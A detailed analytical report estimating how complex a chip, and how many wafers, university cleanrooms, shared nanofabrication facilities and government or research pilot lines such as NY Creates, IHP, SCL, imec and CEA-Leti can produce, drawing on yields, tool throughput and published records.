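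That count stood as the record for such materials until 2025, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced a processor called WUJI with about 5,900 transistors, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025). All About Industries' *Researchers Develop Atomically Thin 32-Bit RISC Processor* gave the exact figure as 5,931. WUJI runs 32-bit RISC-V instructions. It processes one bit per clock cycle, which saves many transistors but means an operation on 32-bit numbers takes 32 cycles. WUJI's transistors are all n-type, like those in the Berkeley students' chips, and have channels 3 µm long.

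WUJI's demonstration consisted of two sums. It added 25 to 1946, the year of the early electronic computer ENIAC, to get 1971, the year of the Intel 4004, and then added another number to the result. Semiconductor Today (2025) reported that WUJI did this at 1 kHz. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) notes that a signal took up to 171 microseconds to pass through the longest chain of logic. That delay limits the clock to less than 6 kHz.

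The Fudan group bought most of its MoS₂-coated sapphire wafers from a company in Shenzhen and turned them into circuits in its own laboratory, which is not necessarily a shared facility.

Low yields explain why nobody has gone far beyond this size. In the Fudan process, 99.92% of single transistors worked, and 99.77% of inverters, the simplest logic gates. But only 7% of the 64-bit registers, which had 1,152 transistors each, worked. If the only fault had been dead transistors, failing independently, about 40% of the registers should have worked (0.9992^1,152). Much of the loss must therefore have come from something else, such as broken connections or transistors that worked alone but were poorly matched to their neighbours. The researchers, quoted in Semiconductor Today, blamed the relatively low grade of their cleanroom and the poor stability of their tools. A complete processor has about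 five times as many transistors as the register, and a 4-inch wafer held only 24 processors, so very few of them may have worked.

Also in 2025, a group at Pennsylvania State University made a computer from two such materials, MoS₂ for the n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for the p-type. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ran at up to 25 kHz on less than 3 volts. Like the Stanford computer, it has a single instruction based on subtraction. *Chips in the Flatland* gives a count of about 1,000 transistors of each type, but this may include transistors on the same sample that were not part of the computer, since Stanford's one-instruction computer needed only 178. According to SciTechDaily, the 2D Crystal Consortium on the university's campus supplied the facilities and tools.

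Other circuits in these materials are of similar size. *Chips in the Flatland* describes a reprogrammable logic chip with about 4,000 transistors and a one-kilobit memory with 6,144. *Large-Scale Integrated Vector-Matrix Multiplication Processor Based on Monolayer MoS2* (2023) describes a chip that performs the multiplications neural networks depend on. Its makers did part of the work in the main cleanroom of EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, using the same model of laser writer as Stanford's. Stanford's writer can draw features of about 0.5 µm, but the EPFL transistors had channels 3.1 µm long.

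A recent one-bit processor in MoS₂ took about 130 batches to develop. Its makers adjusted the growth of the material, the layout and the processing as they went to make the circuits more reliable. By the end, nearly all the individual transistors worked, as did 96.5% of the arithmetic units, but only 61.5% of the latches, which each store a bit. The finished processor had 120 transistors, five more than the one from 2016.

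No processor announced in 2026 appears to have exceeded these counts. The year's main results concern better transistors. *Komputery mogą dostać tranzystory grubości atomu* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that a group led by the University of Tokyo built 224 single transistors from a new material. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that the Belgian research centre imec, with ASML and TSMC, made two-dimensional transistors with 28 nm gates on 300 mm wafers, and that 94% of them worked. That yield is too low for a processor, even though imec and its partners have some of the best equipment in the world. If each transistor had an independent 94% chance of working, a 115-transistor circuit would work less than once in a thousand attempts.

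### Silicon, and a transistor ahead of its time

Universities' most influential work in silicon fabrication has also produced single devices. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel and controls it from one side. When the gate is very short, current leaks underneath it when the transistor is supposed to be off. In 1999 a group at Berkeley under Chenming Hu reported the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stood up from the wafer as a thin fin, with the gate on both sides to reduce the leakage. Its gate was 45 nm long, and some of the group's devices still worked with gates of 18 nm.

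Chip factories were then introducing the 180 nm node, and Intel first sold processors with fin-shaped transistors in 2012, about 13 years after the university made its FinFET. Yet Berkeley's baseline process of 1994 made 2 µm transistors, more than forty times the length of the FinFET's gate. Hu's group could work at the smaller size because it needed only a few good transistors to measure. A government that judged shared facilities by their best published transistor would badly overestimate the complexity of the circuits they can make.

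Berkeley later moved its baseline to 0.35 µm and 6-inch wafers. Its reports on that process mainly cover transistors, test structures and small circuits such as ring oscillators. No university seems to have published a silicon processor as large as RV16X-NANO made entirely in its own cleanroom. Teaching laboratories and older projects may have made larger circuits that few people wrote about, so the record is probably less complete for ordinary silicon than for new materials.

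### A scale from industrial history

Industry passed through the same range of transistor counts in the 1970s. The table compares the academic processors with commercial ones, using approximate figures.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Feature size | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Made by universities* | | | | |
| Stanford nanotube computer | 2013 | 178 | 1 µm | 1 kHz |
| MIT RV16X-NANO | 2019 | 14,702 | 1 µm | 10 kHz (as tested) |
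| Fudan WUJI | 2025 | 5,900 | 3 µm | 1 kHz |
| Penn State one-instruction computer | 2025 | up to 2,000 | — | 25 kHz |
| *Made by industry* | | | | |
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 10 µm | 740 kHz |
| MOS Technology 6502 | 1975 | 3,500 | 8 µm | 1 MHz |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 3 µm | 5 MHz |
| Intel 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 1 µm | 25 MHz |
| Raspberry Pi RP2040 | 2021 | over 13 million | 40 nm | 133 MHz |

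WUJI and RV16X-NANO both fall between two early commercial processors in complexity: the 6502, which powered the Apple II home computer, and the 8086, whose close relative the 8088 powered the first IBM PC. Both are much slower than those processors. WUJI needs at least 32 milliseconds to add two 32-bit numbers. A 6502 would finish hundreds of times sooner, even though it handles only 8 bits at a time and has to do the sum in four parts.

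The RP2040 is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip for controlling devices, and costs about a dollar. Its 264 kilobytes of memory use six transistors per bit, or about 13 million in total, not counting those in its two processors. RV16X-NANO has about a thousandth as many transistors and keeps its main memory on a separate chip. The processors that train large AI models have tens of billions of transistors.

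Intel made the 486 with features of about 1 µm, the same as RV16X-NANO, but the 486 had 80 times as many transistors. Contact aligners and laser writers in many shared facilities can draw lines about that wide, so lithography cannot explain why the academic record falls short of a million transistors.

### A ceiling, or a lack of reasons to go further

The record might be low because university cleanrooms can do no better, or because nobody there has wanted to make a large ordinary processor. There are good reasons to believe the second explanation. Guthaus and colleagues observed that results from old processes are "generally not publishable", and they were writing about circuits that foundries make well. A campus-made silicon processor with 50,000 transistors would be even harder to publish. It would take a doctoral student years to make and perform worse than a chip that costs a dollar.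 A foundry could make the same design more easily.

RV16X-NANO, WUJI and the Penn State computer all appeared in *Nature* because they used new materials, although none could compete on speed with a processor from the 1970s. Silicon circuits can also be published there if the method of making them is new. SciTechDaily's *The Next Computing Revolution May Come From Stacking Chips Like Skyscrapers* reported on a University of Illinois group that did this by building layers of silicon circuits directly on top of one another. In each case the discovery was the material or the process, and a larger processor would have added little unless it made the demonstration more convincing.

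Researchers working with the new materials, though, did have a reason to build larger circuits. The Fudan group, for example, presented its transistor count as a record. But the makers of the 2016 processor named yield as their main difficulty, and the Fudan group's figures show that yield collapses well before circuits reach the size of a full processor. The published counts are therefore probably close to what these laboratories could achieve with these materials at the time.

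It is harder to judge whether silicon would do better. Silicon wafers arrive from the supplier almost free of defects, and a team using them would have no metallic nanotubes to design around and no fragile film to transfer. But silicon CMOS needs ion implants and furnaces at around 1,000 °C, where contamination from other users' work does the most harm, while the MIT process needed no implanter and never heated the wafer above 325 °C. Industry solved the problems of silicon decades ago, though, and published many of the solutions.

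The core of RV16X-NANO covers 0.48 cm². A silicon circuit of that size would have about 130,000 transistors at the 2 µm density estimated earlier for Berkeley's baseline. That density is plausible, since Intel's 80286 of 1982 had 134,000 transistors on a die of about the same area, with features of 1.5 µm. At the assumed 5 faults per cm², about one die in eleven would work. As a rough estimate, a determined team with a stable silicon process might therefore reach 100,000 transistors or somewhat more, several times the academic record. The fault density is a guess, and the team would first have to develop a complete process flow. The makers of the 120-transistor processor needed about 130 batches to get theirs under control.

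## How many wafers a shared facility could produce

A facility's output depends on how many wafers it can finish as well as on its yield, and a low yield matters less to someone who can run thousands of wafers. If one die in eleven works, which is the rough estimate for a silicon circuit of about half a square centimetre, a 100 mm wafer would still carry about a dozen good chips. The number of wafers a project can finish depends on how many machines the facility has, how fast they work, and how much of their time the project can get.

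### One tool of each kind, hundreds of users

Chip factories own many copies of their busiest machines. If an etcher breaks down, the lot (usually 25 wafers processed together) moves to another. A shared facility often has only one tool of a given kind, because it needs a wide range of tools and has little money for duplicates. NNCI's *Nanotechnology Infrastructure of the Future* (2023), a workshop report on what should follow the American network, put the cost of starting a good university cleanroom at about $30 million. A research electron-beam writer alone can cost $5 million.

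The wafers are also small. A 100 mm wafer has a ninth of the area of the 300 mm wafers used in the largest factories, so it carries at most a ninth as many dice of the same size. Users of the i-line stepper at nano@stanford must give advance notice, get approval and pay a conversion fee to expose larger, 150 mm wafers. Some tools load a cassette of wafers automatically, but users load many others by hand. The cleanroom manual of the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility, or SNF, includes instructions for moving wafers with tweezers.

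Users have to share the tools, and the average NNCI site had 954 users in the network's last full year. At SNF, members can normally book a tool only a week ahead, and bookings for some tools are limited, for example to two hours on weekdays between 8 am and 5 pm. If an etcher needs ten minutes per wafer, one etching step for a lot of 25 takes more than four hours, or three such bookings. The cleanroom is open all night, but nobody may do hazardous work there alone, so a night shift needs at least two people.

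A booked tool may not be ready for use. SNF offers only its "best effort" and does not guarantee that equipment will perform. To guard against drift, it recommends a cleaning cycle or a test etch before a critical step. These precautions save wafers but take up tool time, and breakdowns take up more. If each tool were out of order a tenth of the time, a lot going through a 200-step flow would reach a broken tool about 20 times and, without a duplicate, would have to wait for each repair.

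Small facilities have few people to make those repairs. The University of Louisville's *FY16 Annual Report* (2016) lists a cleanroom manager, two process engineers and a research engineer for a $30 million cleanroom. The centre had no service contracts, so its own staff fixed most faults, and they also processed wafers for clients. People other than staff made only 649 visits to the cleanroom that year, or two to three per working day. The centre may be busier now, but it shows that a well-equipped cleanroom can get very few visits.

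### How long an electron beam takes

Electron-beam lithography is the clearest case of a slow tool, because simple arithmetic sets a minimum time. The resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose, and the beam can deliver charge only as fast as its current allows. The writing time T is therefore

T = D·A/I

where D is the dose, A is the area exposed and I is the beam current. Greibe (2015), in *E-beam Lithography Lecture*, gives the same relation for a single dot of the pattern.

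Suppose the resist needs 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Exposing a full square centimetre then takes about 56 hours at a current of 1 nanoampere (nA), and 33 minutes at 100 nA. A 200 mm wafer has an area of 314 cm². If a layer's pattern covers 20% of it, writing that layer takes about 35 hours at 100 nA. A circuit with 20 such layers would take about a month of continuous writing per wafer.

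These are minimum times, since the machine also has to move the wafer and correct the position of the beam. The assumed dose is also fairly low. In tests at Georgia Tech, one common resist needed 250 µC/cm² to print 100 nm circles at the right size and 360 µC/cm² for 50 nm circles. At 360 µC/cm², all the times above would be 80% longer.

Raising the current saves time but makes the beam wider. A larger current usually requires a wider aperture, which lets electrons through farther from the centre of the lens, where the focus is less sharp. Electrons in a dense beam also repel one another, which widens it further. The Niels Bohr Institute's *Recommended parameters for EBL* lists a beam spot of 2.6 nm at 1 nA and 83.3 nm at 60 nA, so the faster setting can't draw the fine lines that are the main reason to use the method. The amount of widening depends on the machine and its settings, but some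 is unavoidable.

The machine's electronics impose another limit. The writer builds up a pattern from dots spaced a distance p apart, and it has to stay on each dot long enough to deliver the dose. Greibe gives the number of dots per second as

f = I/(D·p²)

At a dose of 200 µC/cm² and a current of 100 nA, the writer would have to place two billion dots per second to space them 5 nm apart. At 100 million dots per second, an assumed but realistic rate, it could use only 5 nA at that spacing, and a square centimetre would take 11 hours. To use the full 100 nA at that rate, it would have to space the dots about 22 nm apart. The 33-minute figure is therefore realistic only for fairly coarse patterns.

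Long writing times are also expensive. In 2024, UCSB Nanofab charged companies $540 an hour and academics $180 an hour for its electron-beam writer. At the company rate, one 35-hour layer would cost $18,900. At the University of British Columbia, UBC Nanofab's *Nanofab user fees (effective April 1, 2024)* (2024) lists a similar company rate of 470.25 Canadian dollars an hour.

Researchers avoid most of this writing time by using the electron beam only for the finest lines and printing everything else with light. If the fine lines cover 1% of a 100 mm wafer, writing them takes about nine hours at 5 nA and the same dose. That is practical for a few wafers of experimental transistors, but a production run of a thousand wafers would occupy the writer for a full year.

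### The slowest step sets the rate

A stepper is much faster because it exposes a whole field at once. Moov's *ASML PAS 5500/60*, a reseller's listing for the model Stanford owns, gives the maker's rating of up to 48 wafers per hour at 200 mm. At that rate, a lot of 25 wafers takes about half an hour per layer. In practice, the deep-ultraviolet stepper at UCSB Nanofab typically takes minutes to expose each 100 mm wafer.

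Chipmakers have long used machines of this kind for mass production. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* describes how the memory-chip maker Micron used the PAS 5500/200, the same model RIT has, for the most demanding layers of its chips and later for less critical ones.

But a process flow can run only as fast as its slowest step. The Stanford model, running at its rated speed all year, could expose about 420,000 wafer layers, enough for 21,000 wafers with 20 layers each. If the same flow uses an etcher 15 times, for ten minutes per wafer each time, each wafer needs two and a half hours of etching, and a single etcher running nonstop could process only about 3,500 wafers a year. If one layer needed 35 hours of electron-beam writing per wafer, the limit would fall to 250 wafers a year, and the stepper would be idle nearly all the time.

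The etching times are assumptions, and real process flows vary widely. Some steps also handle many wafers at once. A furnace step may take hours, for example, but it can heat a whole batch together. A factory buys more of its slow tools until they keep up with the fast ones, but managers of a shared facility have little reason to balance their tools for one flow, because those tools serve hundreds of projects.

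### An upper estimate from facility hours

Few facilities publish how many wafers they process, but the American network, NNCI, publishes facility hours, which count users' time in the cleanroom plus time on tools that ran while the user was outside. Its average site logged about 75,000 of these hours in the network's last full year.

Suppose a lot of 25 wafers takes 400 facility hours, which allows two hours for each step of a 200-step flow. If every hour at the average site went to making the same circuit, the site would finish about 190 lots a year, or 4,700 wafers. The 400 hours are an assumption, so the table also shows the results for a faster and a slower process.

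| Site | Facility hours per year | Wafers at 200 hours per lot | Wafers at 400 hours per lot | Wafers at 1,000 hours per lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 8,926 | 1,100 | 560 | 220 |
| Average | 75,191 | 9,400 | 4,700 | 1,900 |
| Largest | 233,236 | 29,000 | 15,000 | 5,800 |

No real site would come near these figures. Many of the hours were spent on microscopes and similar instruments. The calculation also assumes that everyone else stops work, that no wafers are lost, and that the hours are on the right tools, since extra time on an evaporator can't make up for a shortage of time on the etcher.

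The estimate might be too low because it counts hours of people's time in the cleanroom, and a well-organised crew can run several machines at once. A university could exceed the number of wafers in the table if it gave its whole cleanroom to one process, hired shifts of operators and bought duplicates of the slow tools. But this would turn the shared facility into a small factory and displace hundreds of users, who would notice the change.

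The hours that companies already use are a more realistic guide to how much time one large project could get. Harvard's Center for Nanoscale Systems, one of the busier sites, logged about 26,400 hours from small companies, 19% of its total. Many companies shared those hours, but if one had used them all for the same 400-hour process, it would have made about 1,650 wafers. One person working 2,000 hours a year could complete about five lots, or 125 wafers, and would use 25 times as many hours as the network's average user.

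Industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production, usually per month. A large commercial fab starts tens of thousands of 300 mm wafers a month. Taking 50,000 as a round figure, it would start 600,000 a year. If the average shared facility's 4,700 wafers were 100 mm across, they would have the same total area as about 520 of the commercial fab's wafers, which that fab would start in about eight hours.

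Yield reduces the output further. At about a dozen good chips per wafer, 4,700 wafers would give about 56,000 chips with 130,000 transistors each. Together they would have about 7 billion transistors, fewer than a single processor used to train large AI models. This calculation combines several guesses, including the defect density, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### What companies make in shared facilities

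Some companies make products in university cleanrooms, usually in small numbers. The best-documented example is Low Noise Factory, a Swedish company whose amplifiers boost very faint signals in radio telescopes and quantum computers. It makes its transistors from indium phosphide in the cleanroom at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. According to Myfab, the Swedish network that includes this cleanroom, the company's own process engineers do the work with electron-beam and laser lithography, and using the shared cleanroom saves the company the cost of building a fab.

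Chalmers' *Provides the researchers at the fronts of physics*, an undated profile from about 2018, reports that the company made up to a thousand amplifiers a year with nine employees. It began with a few hundred transistors on pieces of indium phosphide about a centimetre across. By the time of the profile, it could fit 50,000 on a wafer the size of a CD. Its founder, Niklas Wadefalk, credited the improvement to years of feedback between the company and the university.

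A thousand amplifiers a year need very few wafers. In *An InP MMIC process optimized for low noise at Cryo*, Nilsson, Wadefalk and colleagues described an integrated version in which a 4-inch wafer can hold more than 4,000 three-stage amplifiers. If every one worked and each product used one, a single wafer would cover four years of sales at that rate. The company certainly needs more wafers than that because of losses, testing and its range of models, but it can run a successful business on an output that would be tiny for a chip factory. It can also use slow electron-beam writing, since customers pay for exceptionally low noise and each amplifier needs only a few transistors.

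Sensors are another product suited to small batches. CardioMEMS, a company that grew out of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an implant that measures blood pressure near the heart. NNCI lists "small batch manufacturing" and prototypes for clinical trials among the work the university's cleanroom supported, but gives no quantities.

Other companies use shared facilities mainly for development. NNCI lists Lumotive and NLM Photonics, which both work on optical chips, as users of the University of Washington's facility, and says some companies there later built their own laboratories. AdvR, a photonics company, has used Montana State University's facilities since 2004. It has gradually acquired some equipment of its own but still depends on the university for advanced development. At Harvard, Amazon Web Services has paid for some of the equipment as part of a partnership in quantum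 networking and integrated photonics.

More than 800 companies used about 150,000 hours, or about 13% of the network's total. At 400 hours per lot, that would be enough time to make about 9,500 wafers nationwide. Much of the time must have gone to measurements and experiments, so companies probably finished far fewer wafers for sale.

These products have little in common with a processor. An amplifier may need only a few excellent transistors, and a pressure sensor may need none. Their makers' success is good evidence that a company can manufacture in a shared facility for years, but weak evidence that it could make complex digital chips there in any quantity.

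### Rules on production runs

Facilities differ on whether users may manufacture products. Stanford's SNF accepts almost any research and development, including prototypes, from universities, companies and government bodies, but "strictly" prohibits the production of devices for sale. Chalmers presents Low Noise Factory's business as a success, but it would break Stanford's rules. The Stanford rule does not set a maximum number of wafers.

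MIT.nano, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's shared facility, limits volume more directly. Under its *Criteria for non-academic projects*, it rejects a company's project if the added load would harm other projects, and it gives admitted projects the same priority as student research. Staff generally do not process wafers for companies, so a company has to supply its own trained engineer. MIT.nano's *User policies* (2022) restrict users to the materials and workflow that staff have approved, and allow after-hours work on some instruments only once staff have verified the user's skill. None of these conditions concerns production as such, but a large production run would have trouble meeting them.

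Other facilities limit commercial work mainly through price. Academics at the University of Waterloo in Canada may make devices for industrial clients for a fee, but QNFCF's *Facility Use Policy* asks them to set up a separate account for this work and pay industrial rates. In 2024, UCSB Nanofab charged companies $139 an hour and academics $37.50 for use of the main cleanroom and nearly all its equipment. A 400-hour lot would cost a company $55,600, or about $2,200 per wafer, before wages, masks and materials. A firm that sells specialised sensors can afford this, but someone who wants ordinary digital chips would get far more for the money from a foundry with an old process.

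The people who run the American network do not see it as a manufacturer. Participants in the workshop behind NNCI's 2023 report said its role was to help with small-scale proofs of concept and then connect companies with commercial plants. They acknowledged that some start-ups have no other way to turn research into a product. They suggested that a future network might rent cleanroom space to companies, give them priority on tools, and perhaps include a few pilot-scale manufacturing facilities. These changes would let one company produce more, but the NSF programme that replaces the network will not pay for buildings or machines, so the money would have to come from elsewhere.

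## National laboratories and pilot lines that can make standard chips

A shared facility would have to become a small factory to finish thousands of wafers a year. Some governments and research institutes already run such factories as research fabs, where employees take wafers through a fixed process on industrial tools. The best-documented chips from these fabs are far more complex than any processor a university has published from its own cleanroom.

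Sandia National Laboratories, which makes parts for US nuclear weapons, produces chips at the 350 nm node in its MESA complex in New Mexico. RIT's stepper can print features that small too, so finer lithography is not the main reason Sandia can make standard chips. RIT's documented process was far coarser and had only two layers of metal, while Sandia's has five, and its staff polish the wafer flat as they build up the layers. Sandia's *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* describes the line as the primary supplier of custom radiation-hardened chips for warhead refurbishment and satellites. Sandia has counted more than 30,000 deliveries of such chips to weapons programmes.

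### Lines that make complete processors

A process design kit is a good sign that a line can make a whole processor. The kit is a set of files that describe the line's transistors and the rules for drawing them, so an engineer can design a chip for the line without visiting it. But the kit is useful only if the process stays consistent from month to month, which few hands-on cleanrooms could guarantee.

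IHP, a state-funded German institute in Frankfurt (Oder), publishes its process design kit for anyone to download. Herman (2025), in *Open-source process design kit based on IHP-SG13G2 technology*, describes a line that runs around the clock on 200 mm wafers and makes prototypes and small production runs. Its 130 nm process is a form of BiCMOS, which adds a second kind of transistor to CMOS for very fast radio circuits.

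Academics from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna used this line to make a complete processor. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) report in *Basilisk* that their chip has a 64-bit RISC-V core that can run Linux, a memory controller, a video output and USB ports. It covers 34 mm² and runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. The design measures 2.7 million gate equivalents, a unit based on the area of a simple four-transistor logic gate. That corresponds to roughly 11 million transistors, more than 700 times as many as in RV16X-NANO. The conversion is approximate because memory fills much of the chip, but the logic cells alone correspond to more than 4 million transistors.

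The Basilisk group designed the chip with free, open-source software, and IHP's staff made it. Sauter and colleagues measured ten packaged chips but did not report how many of the dies worked. They said Basilisk was, to their knowledge, the largest chip anyone had designed entirely with open tools. Commercial software may therefore allow larger designs on the same line.

The main limit on IHP's customers is the number of chips they can get. Most use a multi-project wafer run, in which many designs share one set of masks and one batch of wafers. Herman gave planned prices for open-source designs of about €2,800 per mm² for the full process and €1,000 per mm² for a CMOS-only version, if customers together book enough area. A design of Basilisk's size would cost about €96,000 with the full process or €34,000 with CMOS only. A typical order includes just 20 bare dies and would take six to eight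 months. Customers who want more can pay for their own wafers, but IHP relies on a commercial foundry for large volumes. Semiconductor Today's *X-FAB expands IHP collaboration by licensing 130nm SiGe BiCMOS* (2022) reported that X-FAB had licensed the technology to serve high-volume customers.

India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) has a 180 nm CMOS process on 200 mm wafers. Basu (2019), in *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology*, says SCL adapted the process from the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor and offers four to six metal layers. According to ISRO, India's space agency, SCL used this line to fabricate the 32-bit VIKRAM3201 processor, which ISRO qualified for use in launch vehicles.

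MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the US government on an Air Force base near Boston, has a finer process. Its 200 mm line makes 90 nm CMOS circuits in a thin layer of silicon on an insulator. According to the laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory*, about 60 staff work three shifts a day, five days a week, on more than 40 programmes. Many of these make something other than a processor, such as camera sensors for spacecraft or superconducting circuits. An outside customer can sign a test agreement and have the staff make products from the laboratory's range, which runs from a complete device down to a single layer of crystal.

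The laboratory also claims to be the only non-commercial US silicon fab that can print 100 nm features with light. That is hard to reconcile with the tools at the much larger research complex that the non-profit NY Creates runs in Albany, New York. NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists 300 mm tools and the fabrication of customers' 65 nm designs "on established CMOS process flow".

TSMC used a 65 nm process to make Nvidia's GT200, a graphics processor sold in 2008 with 1.4 billion transistors on a 5.76 cm² die. Albany's process may not suit so large a design, and its yield could be much lower than TSMC's. Still, a 65 nm process is far more advanced than the technology behind the best university-made processors, which have 1 µm features.

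### What an EUV machine adds

NY Creates is also one of the very few organisations that own a machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but this does not by itself show that Albany can make the most advanced processors. NY Creates offers customers complete designs only at 65 nm. It says its tools are capable of "development" at the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, and it describes its EUV work as research and prototyping down to the 2 nm node.

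The lithography machine handles only one kind of step, so someone still has to develop the rest of the process flow. In theory, the narrowest lines it can print in a regular pattern are a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide an angle of light the optics can focus. At EUV's wavelength of 13.5 nm, the limit is about 10 nm with the standard aperture of 0.33 and about 6 nm with the newer "High NA" aperture of 0.55. Some university electron-beam writers can already draw lines that narrow, but much more slowly than EUV.

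In 2021 IBM announced a 2 nm test chip that its researchers had made in Albany. The Japanese company Rapidus then agreed to bring the technology to mass production, which required building its own factory in Hokkaido and spending years developing the process. The Albany facility can therefore produce working transistors, and probably small circuits, at the most advanced nodes, but that is not the same as having a process that yields finished processors.

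The High NA machine is even further from production. NY Creates expected to switch on the machine's light for the first time before the end of 2026. The centre that houses it is a $10 billion partnership, with $9 billion from companies such as IBM, Micron and Applied Materials and $1 billion from New York State. The companies are paying to learn how to use the machine before they install it in their own factories.

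Imec does similar work in Leuven, Belgium. In February 2026 it opened a 2,000 m² cleanroom extension for NanoIC, a European pilot line for chips beyond the 2 nm node, and imec (2026) put its total cleanroom area at over 12,000 m². *NanoIC Pilot Line*, by Tyndall, an Irish partner in the project, says the line should produce stable baseline flows at technology readiness levels 4 to 6. On this nine-level scale, level 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory, level 6 that it works in realistic conditions, and level 9 that it is in regular use. Even if NanoIC succeeds completely, its flows will need further development before a factory can sell chips made with them.

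CEA-Leti, a French public laboratory in Grenoble, opened the FAMES pilot line in January 2026. FAMES is developing 10 nm and 7 nm processes that, like Lincoln Laboratory's, build transistors in a thin layer of silicon on an insulator. CEA-Leti's *A new era for European semiconductors begins in Grenoble* (2026) describes a new cleanroom for 300 mm equipment that brings the site's total to 14,000 m². According to Industrial News' *FAMES Pilot Line Launches Open-Access Call for Chip Industry To Submit Proposals*, users can get a "pathfinding" design kit for estimating how a circuit would perform in a future process, and another for designing chips to be made on a multi-project wafer. Users can also request a single process step, so a company can use FAMES without receiving a working circuit.

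Fraunhofer IPMS, a German institute in Dresden, specialises in single steps in chipmaking at its 300 mm site. Fraunhofer IPMS's *300 mm CMOS Cleanroom* offers chipmakers and their suppliers more than 80 processing and analysis tools for tasks such as polishing, depositing a film or testing a new machine. A chipmaker might send wafers from its own factory and take them back after one layer has been added. Despite the site's modern equipment, its services do not include making a complete processor.

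The institute's separate 200 mm line makes finished devices, mostly tiny mechanical parts such as movable mirrors on top of CMOS circuits. Fraunhofer IPMS's *200 mm Cleanroom Infrastructure* lists many tools, including a scanner that can print lines 130 nm wide, but no ion implanter, so the CMOS circuits under the mirrors probably come from another factory.

### How much these lines could produce

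The table gives the stated process and output of each line. It leaves out research lines in China for lack of reliable capacity figures.

| Site | Owner or operator | Process | Wafer size | Stated output | Work for outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NY Creates, Albany | Non-profit with state funding | 65 nm | 300 mm | Over 10,000 full-flow wafer starts a year | Complete chips; process research to 2 nm |
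| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | MIT, for the US government | 90 nm | 200 mm | — | Complete chips or single layers |
| Sandia MESA | US Department of Energy | 350 nm | 200 mm | Over 30,000 radiation-hardened chips in total | Complete chips |
| IHP | State-funded German institute | 130 nm | 200 mm | Prototypes and low volume | Complete chips |
| SCL | Indian government | 180 nm | 200 mm | 700 wafer starts a month | Complete chips |
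| Fraunhofer IPMS | German research organisation | Mechanical devices on CMOS | 200 mm | About 1,000 wafer starts a month | Sensors, mirrors |
| Fraunhofer IPMS | German research organisation | Single steps | 300 mm | — | Process and equipment tests |
| imec | Belgian non-profit | Beyond 2 nm, in development | 300 mm | — | Process research |
| CEA-Leti | French public laboratory | 10 nm and 7 nm, in development | 300 mm | — | Process steps, shared runs |

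Albany's figure of 10,000 wafer starts refers to wafers that go through the full flow. As an alternative, NY Creates lists more than 40,000 "short-loop" starts, in which wafers go through only part of the flow to test a few steps. Both kinds of work use the same machines, so every research wafer reduces the capacity left for complete chips, and Albany probably finishes far fewer than 10,000 complete wafers in a normal year.

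Even so, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 95 dies the size of the GT200, so 10,000 wafers could carry about 950,000. At an assumed defect density of 1 fault per cm², the clustered-fault formula used earlier gives a yield of about 7%, or some 63,000 working chips with 1.4 billion transistors each. The corresponding estimate for an average shared facility was 56,000 chips with only 130,000 transistors each. Both figures are maximums that assume the site abandons all its other work. The defect densities are guesses, but errors in them could not account for a difference of about ten thousandfold in transistors per chip.

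Albany is still small compared with industry. A commercial fab with 600,000 wafer starts a year would start Albany's 10,000 wafers in about six days. The difference is also large at older nodes. EE Times' *SkyWater Quadruples Capacity with Infineon Acquisition* (2025) reported that the US foundry SkyWater would reach about 400,000 wafers a year after buying a 200 mm plant in Texas for nodes from 130 nm to 65 nm. SCL's 700 wafers a month, or 8,400 a year, are about 2% of that.

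SCL may not use all of its capacity. The trade magazine Machinist reported that a modernisation project would roughly double capacity, from 700 to 1,500 wafer starts a month. But Sharma (2025), in *Govt to infuse ₹4.5K-cr in SCL Mohali*, reported that the responsible minister promised a hundredfold increase in production over three years and an investment of 45 billion rupees (about $500 million). Both can be true only if SCL now runs far below capacity or if the minister was measuring something other than wafers. One plausible reason for low output is the plant's outdated machinery, which often needs repair, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid of Mohali*.

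### California's network of university and defence fabs

California DREAMS, in Southern California, connects hands-on cleanrooms with industrial lines. It is one of the regional hubs of the Microelectronics Commons, a US military programme that helps researchers turn laboratory devices into products, and it sells fabrication services through MOSIS 2.0. MOSIS 2.0's *Nanofab Prototyping* lists the seven university cleanrooms and three fabs owned by the defence companies Northrop Grumman, Teledyne and HRL Laboratories. A customer could develop a device at a university and then have one of these companies make it in the volumes the military needs.

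Those devices are likely to resemble the examples that MOSIS 2.0 offers. Several of these are fast transistors in gallium nitride, gallium arsenide or indium phosphide, materials common in radar and radio equipment. The silicon examples are an optical waveguide, a pressure sensor and a probe for recording from nerve cells. None is a digital processor, although MOSIS 2.0 claims that some of its partners have experience with silicon CMOS. It also advertises work on wafers up to 300 mm, but the university tools it lists accept 200 mm at most.

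Customers can draw a process flow in an online tool and send it to MOSIS 2.0's engineers for comment. So far, the engineers coordinate different processes rather than run a common one. MOSIS 2.0 warns that specifications vary by facility and by tool, so an etching recipe from one campus might remove too much material at another.

A common set of tested recipes would ease several limits of shared cleanrooms. A wafer could move to another campus for a step that the first campus can't perform. If a stepper broke down, the project could use a different one. Regular measurements would show which steps lose the most wafers, and even a small improvement at each step would save many wafers over a long flow. In time, the universities might have a process stable enough for a design kit.

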